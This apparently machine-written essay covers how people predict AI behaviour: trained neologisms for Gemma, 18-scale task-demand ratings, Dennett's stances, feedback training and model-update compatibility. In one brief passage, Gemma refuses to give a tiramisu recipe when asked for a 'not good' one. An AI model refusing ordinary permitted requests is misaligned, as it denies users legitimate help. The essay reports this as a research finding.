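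Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a number inside a network that OpenAI studied in 2017. It tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would write the word with a small M, for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways that nobody has worked out. A new word is also short enough to use in a sentence. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing each pattern in full would take too long.

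One objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but say that long descriptions make communication difficult, just as it would be hard to talk about houses if people had to describe one each time. This argument shows that new words are convenient, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

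Hewitt and colleagues also argue against the suggestion that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. They expect machines that surpass people at a task to develop more concepts that people lack. Their example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

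Researchers added new words to Gemma, a Google language model, to show how such words might work. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when a user doesn't include any of them.

The new "length" word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the length of the response is at least 600 words." Gemma met the requested length much more often with the new word than with "ensure", which never worked in the test.

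The "diversity" word makes Gemma give more varied answers. In their test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten attempts with a probability of

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

But Gemma tends to guess 5 or 7, so its chance of success is only about 20% even after 100 attempts, roughly the share of secret numbers that are 5 or 7 (2/9 ≈ 22%). With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied more and its chance rose sharply.

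People can use both words to tell Gemma what they want, but they learn little about Gemma from them. Hewitt and colleagues trained a third word that was meant to help with this. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. This is consistent with the low scores Gemma often gave refusals, but people could have learned about those by reading the scores, without the new word.

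A word can also control a model without helping people understand it. In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, shrank from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker could learn that "lack" shortens answers, but would be unlikely to predict it and still wouldn't know why.

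The follow-up also weakens the argument that existing words are inadequate. Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma to describe each word in plain English. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. The new words covered 92% of the distance on average, and Gemma's longer descriptions covered 83% when used in their place. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and the first one Gemma suggested covered 25%.

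So ordinary English did almost as well as the new words when the descriptions could be long. These concepts were fairly easy to put into English, because the researchers had used English instructions to produce the training examples. Concepts that nobody can yet describe would be a harder test. The figures also measure how well people can control Gemma, not whether they can predict it.

### Measuring what a task demands

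A person could ask what abilities a task requires and whether the model has enough of each, instead of asking whether the task feels hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) turned this into a measurement system in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's beliefs. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it.

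GPT-4o applied the written rules for these scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings agreed well with those five people had settled on for a sample of questions.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, provided no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. It should therefore solve a little more than half of the questions at level 4, and far more at level 2. Unlike a percentage score, this number shouldn't fall just because a test includes more hard questions.

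Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the version of the study that *Nature* published, compare one model's abilities with the demands of a school word problem and of a hard olympiad problem. The model is a small one that learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Suppose that the chance of meeting each demand follows a steeper version of the Rasch model:

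1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (ability − demand)))

where 1.5 is a made-up number that sets how quickly success falls as demands rise. For three of the scales, this gives:

| Scale | Model's ability | School problem: demand | Chance | Olympiad problem: demand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 98% | 5 | 32% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 99% | 4 | 61% |
| Learning and abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | over 99% | 4 | 57% |

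If the model had to meet all three demands separately, it would solve the school problem about 97% of the time and the olympiad problem about 11% of the time. The olympiad demands are also only illustrative, since Zhou and colleagues put them at around 4, with some as high as 5. The model actually averaged 90.5% on the school collection and 13.3% on the olympiad collection.

Separate scales can also explain results that a single measure of difficulty can't. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, requires less reasoning than an easier set of olympiad problems. Yet this model scored slightly lower on GPQA, 59.1% against 61.8%, because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

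Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 models. The program receives a question's 18 ratings, plus a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. They tested each program on pairs of questions, one that its model had got right and one that its model had got wrong. On the kinds of task used in training, the programs gave the question the model had got right a higher chance 84% of the time on average. This fell to 81% for new tasks and 75% for new collections of questions.

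A language model trained to make the same predictions directly from the text also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but it dropped to 79% on new tasks and lost much more accuracy than the simple program on new collections. A model's average score is useless for making these predictions because it gives every question the same chance of success.

These are good results for telling questions apart, but a computer made the predictions. People can rate the demands fairly consistently, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people can combine 18 ratings into a good forecast. People might not need all 18, since six of the scales predicted almost as well, and a person could plausibly keep six in mind.

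The scales also partly reflect a human point of view. Most describe abilities in terms that psychologists developed for people, and the time scale is explicitly about a human reader. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 failed almost completely with a shift of two but not with a shift of three, although both tasks should get nearly the same ratings on every scale except the one for how unusual a task is. A person using the scales would need to know that hardly anyone uses a shift of two to predict this failure. So far, the scales cover only text, so they can't predict failures on rope puzzles.

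### Dennett's three stances

Measurements help only if a person has decided what kind of thing they are predicting. In his 1971 essay "Intentional Systems", the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a system's behavior, using a chess computer as his example. From the physical stance, a person uses the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they use knowledge of how it is meant to work, such as its program, and assume it won't break down. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and work out what such an agent would do.

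Dennett thought that a person playing against a very good chess program would have to use the intentional stance. The program's code is too complex for even its designers to follow during a game, so the person's best hope is to look for the program's best move and expect the program to play it.

The three stances make different predictions about the text that GPT-4 decoded as "a bridge of their own" when the correct last word was "owl":

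| Stance | Likely prediction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | "own" | Requires calculating everything that the machine does |
| Design, based on the training objective | "own", or at least a high risk of it | Requires knowing how the training shaped the model |
| Intentional | "owl" | Assumes that a system that knows the rule will apply it |

The physical stance is hopeless in practice, because a person would have to do billions of multiplications to predict a single token.

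The design stance is harder to apply to a network than to an ordinary program. Anyone who read the code of a decoding program would correctly predict that it outputs "owl". Nobody wrote a decoding rule for GPT-4, so the closest thing to its design is the training objective, which McCoy and colleagues used to predict such errors. But a person who takes "design" to mean what OpenAI wanted the model to do will wrongly expect "owl".

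The intentional stance fails here because GPT-4 did not reliably act on the rule. After the mistake, someone could reasonably say that GPT-4 "expected the sentence to make sense", but the same person would probably have said that it "understood the cipher" if it had answered correctly.

The intentional stance assumes that the machine is rational, whereas human projection assumes that it is like a person. But people who take the intentional stance can easily start projecting, because they have to decide what the machine's goals are and may use their own, as people did when He and colleagues asked them to predict GPT-4o's choices.

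The intentional stance is still useful for predicting what a system will try to do. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a cheap flight can expect it to look for cheap flights, without knowing anything about its training. To predict where it will make mistakes, they would do better to consider what it was trained to do and what information it has access to. The experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with a neutral "black box" suggests that people rely less on comparisons with humans when the system isn't presented in a way that encourages them.

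### Practice with feedback

Practice with feedback can teach people how a system tends to behave even if they have no theory about it, as it did for the people who predicted the behaviour of Vicki, a network that answers questions about photographs. But the participants in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment still favoured the AI over equally accurate people after plenty of feedback.

A program can also choose the practice cases. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at MIT used a program to find groups of cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little. The program described each group in words, and people then practised on examples with feedback. The training improved accuracy by about 5% when people used AI to look for traffic lights in blurred pictures, but had no clear benefit when they used a chatbot to answer questions. A lesson about blurred pictures taken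 at night is probably easier to apply than one about a loosely defined kind of question.

Such lessons work only if the system's errors follow a pattern that people can recognise. Someone can learn that a model miscounts long lists, but can't learn to predict which of two similar lists it will miscount if that depends on how a program splits them into tokens.

### When the next model arrives

Practice also takes time, and companies replace their models every few months. Even if a new model is better overall, what people learned about the old one can become harmful.

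Suppose a model fails 20% of tasks, and its user has learned exactly which ones and does those without the model, so every task is done correctly. A new model fails only 10% of tasks, but half of those are tasks the old model handled well. If the user keeps the same habits, 5% of tasks now go wrong, even though the new model fails half as often.

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this effect in experiments in which people learned when to trust an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could make the person and the adviser less accurate together, if it introduced errors where people had learned to expect none. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility as

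tasks that both versions get right / tasks that the old version gets right

In the example above, this is 75 / 80 ≈ 94%. The problem doesn't show up in the average score, which rises from 80% to 90%.

Some lessons about language models stay true longer than others. GPT-4 failed at rare versions of common tasks and did worse when the right answer was an improbable text. On the same tests, o1 had mostly overcome the first weakness but still had the second. The difficulty ranking that Kordi and colleagues built also held for models they hadn't used to create it. So a general idea of which tasks are risky is probably more likely to apply to a new model than a list of particular failures.

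The scales that Zhou and colleagues developed separate knowledge about questions from knowledge about a particular model. A question's ratings stay the same when a company releases a new model, but someone has to measure the new model's abilities by giving it the rated questions. The lessons that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are even more durable, because a good idea about chess remains useful when AlphaZero is no longer in use.

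An ordinary user can repeat a few tasks from their own work with each new model, but this catches only common failures. If a model now fails one in 20 tasks of a kind it used to handle well, trying 20 of them has about a 64% chance of revealing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). The user would need to try 59 to raise that chance to 95%.
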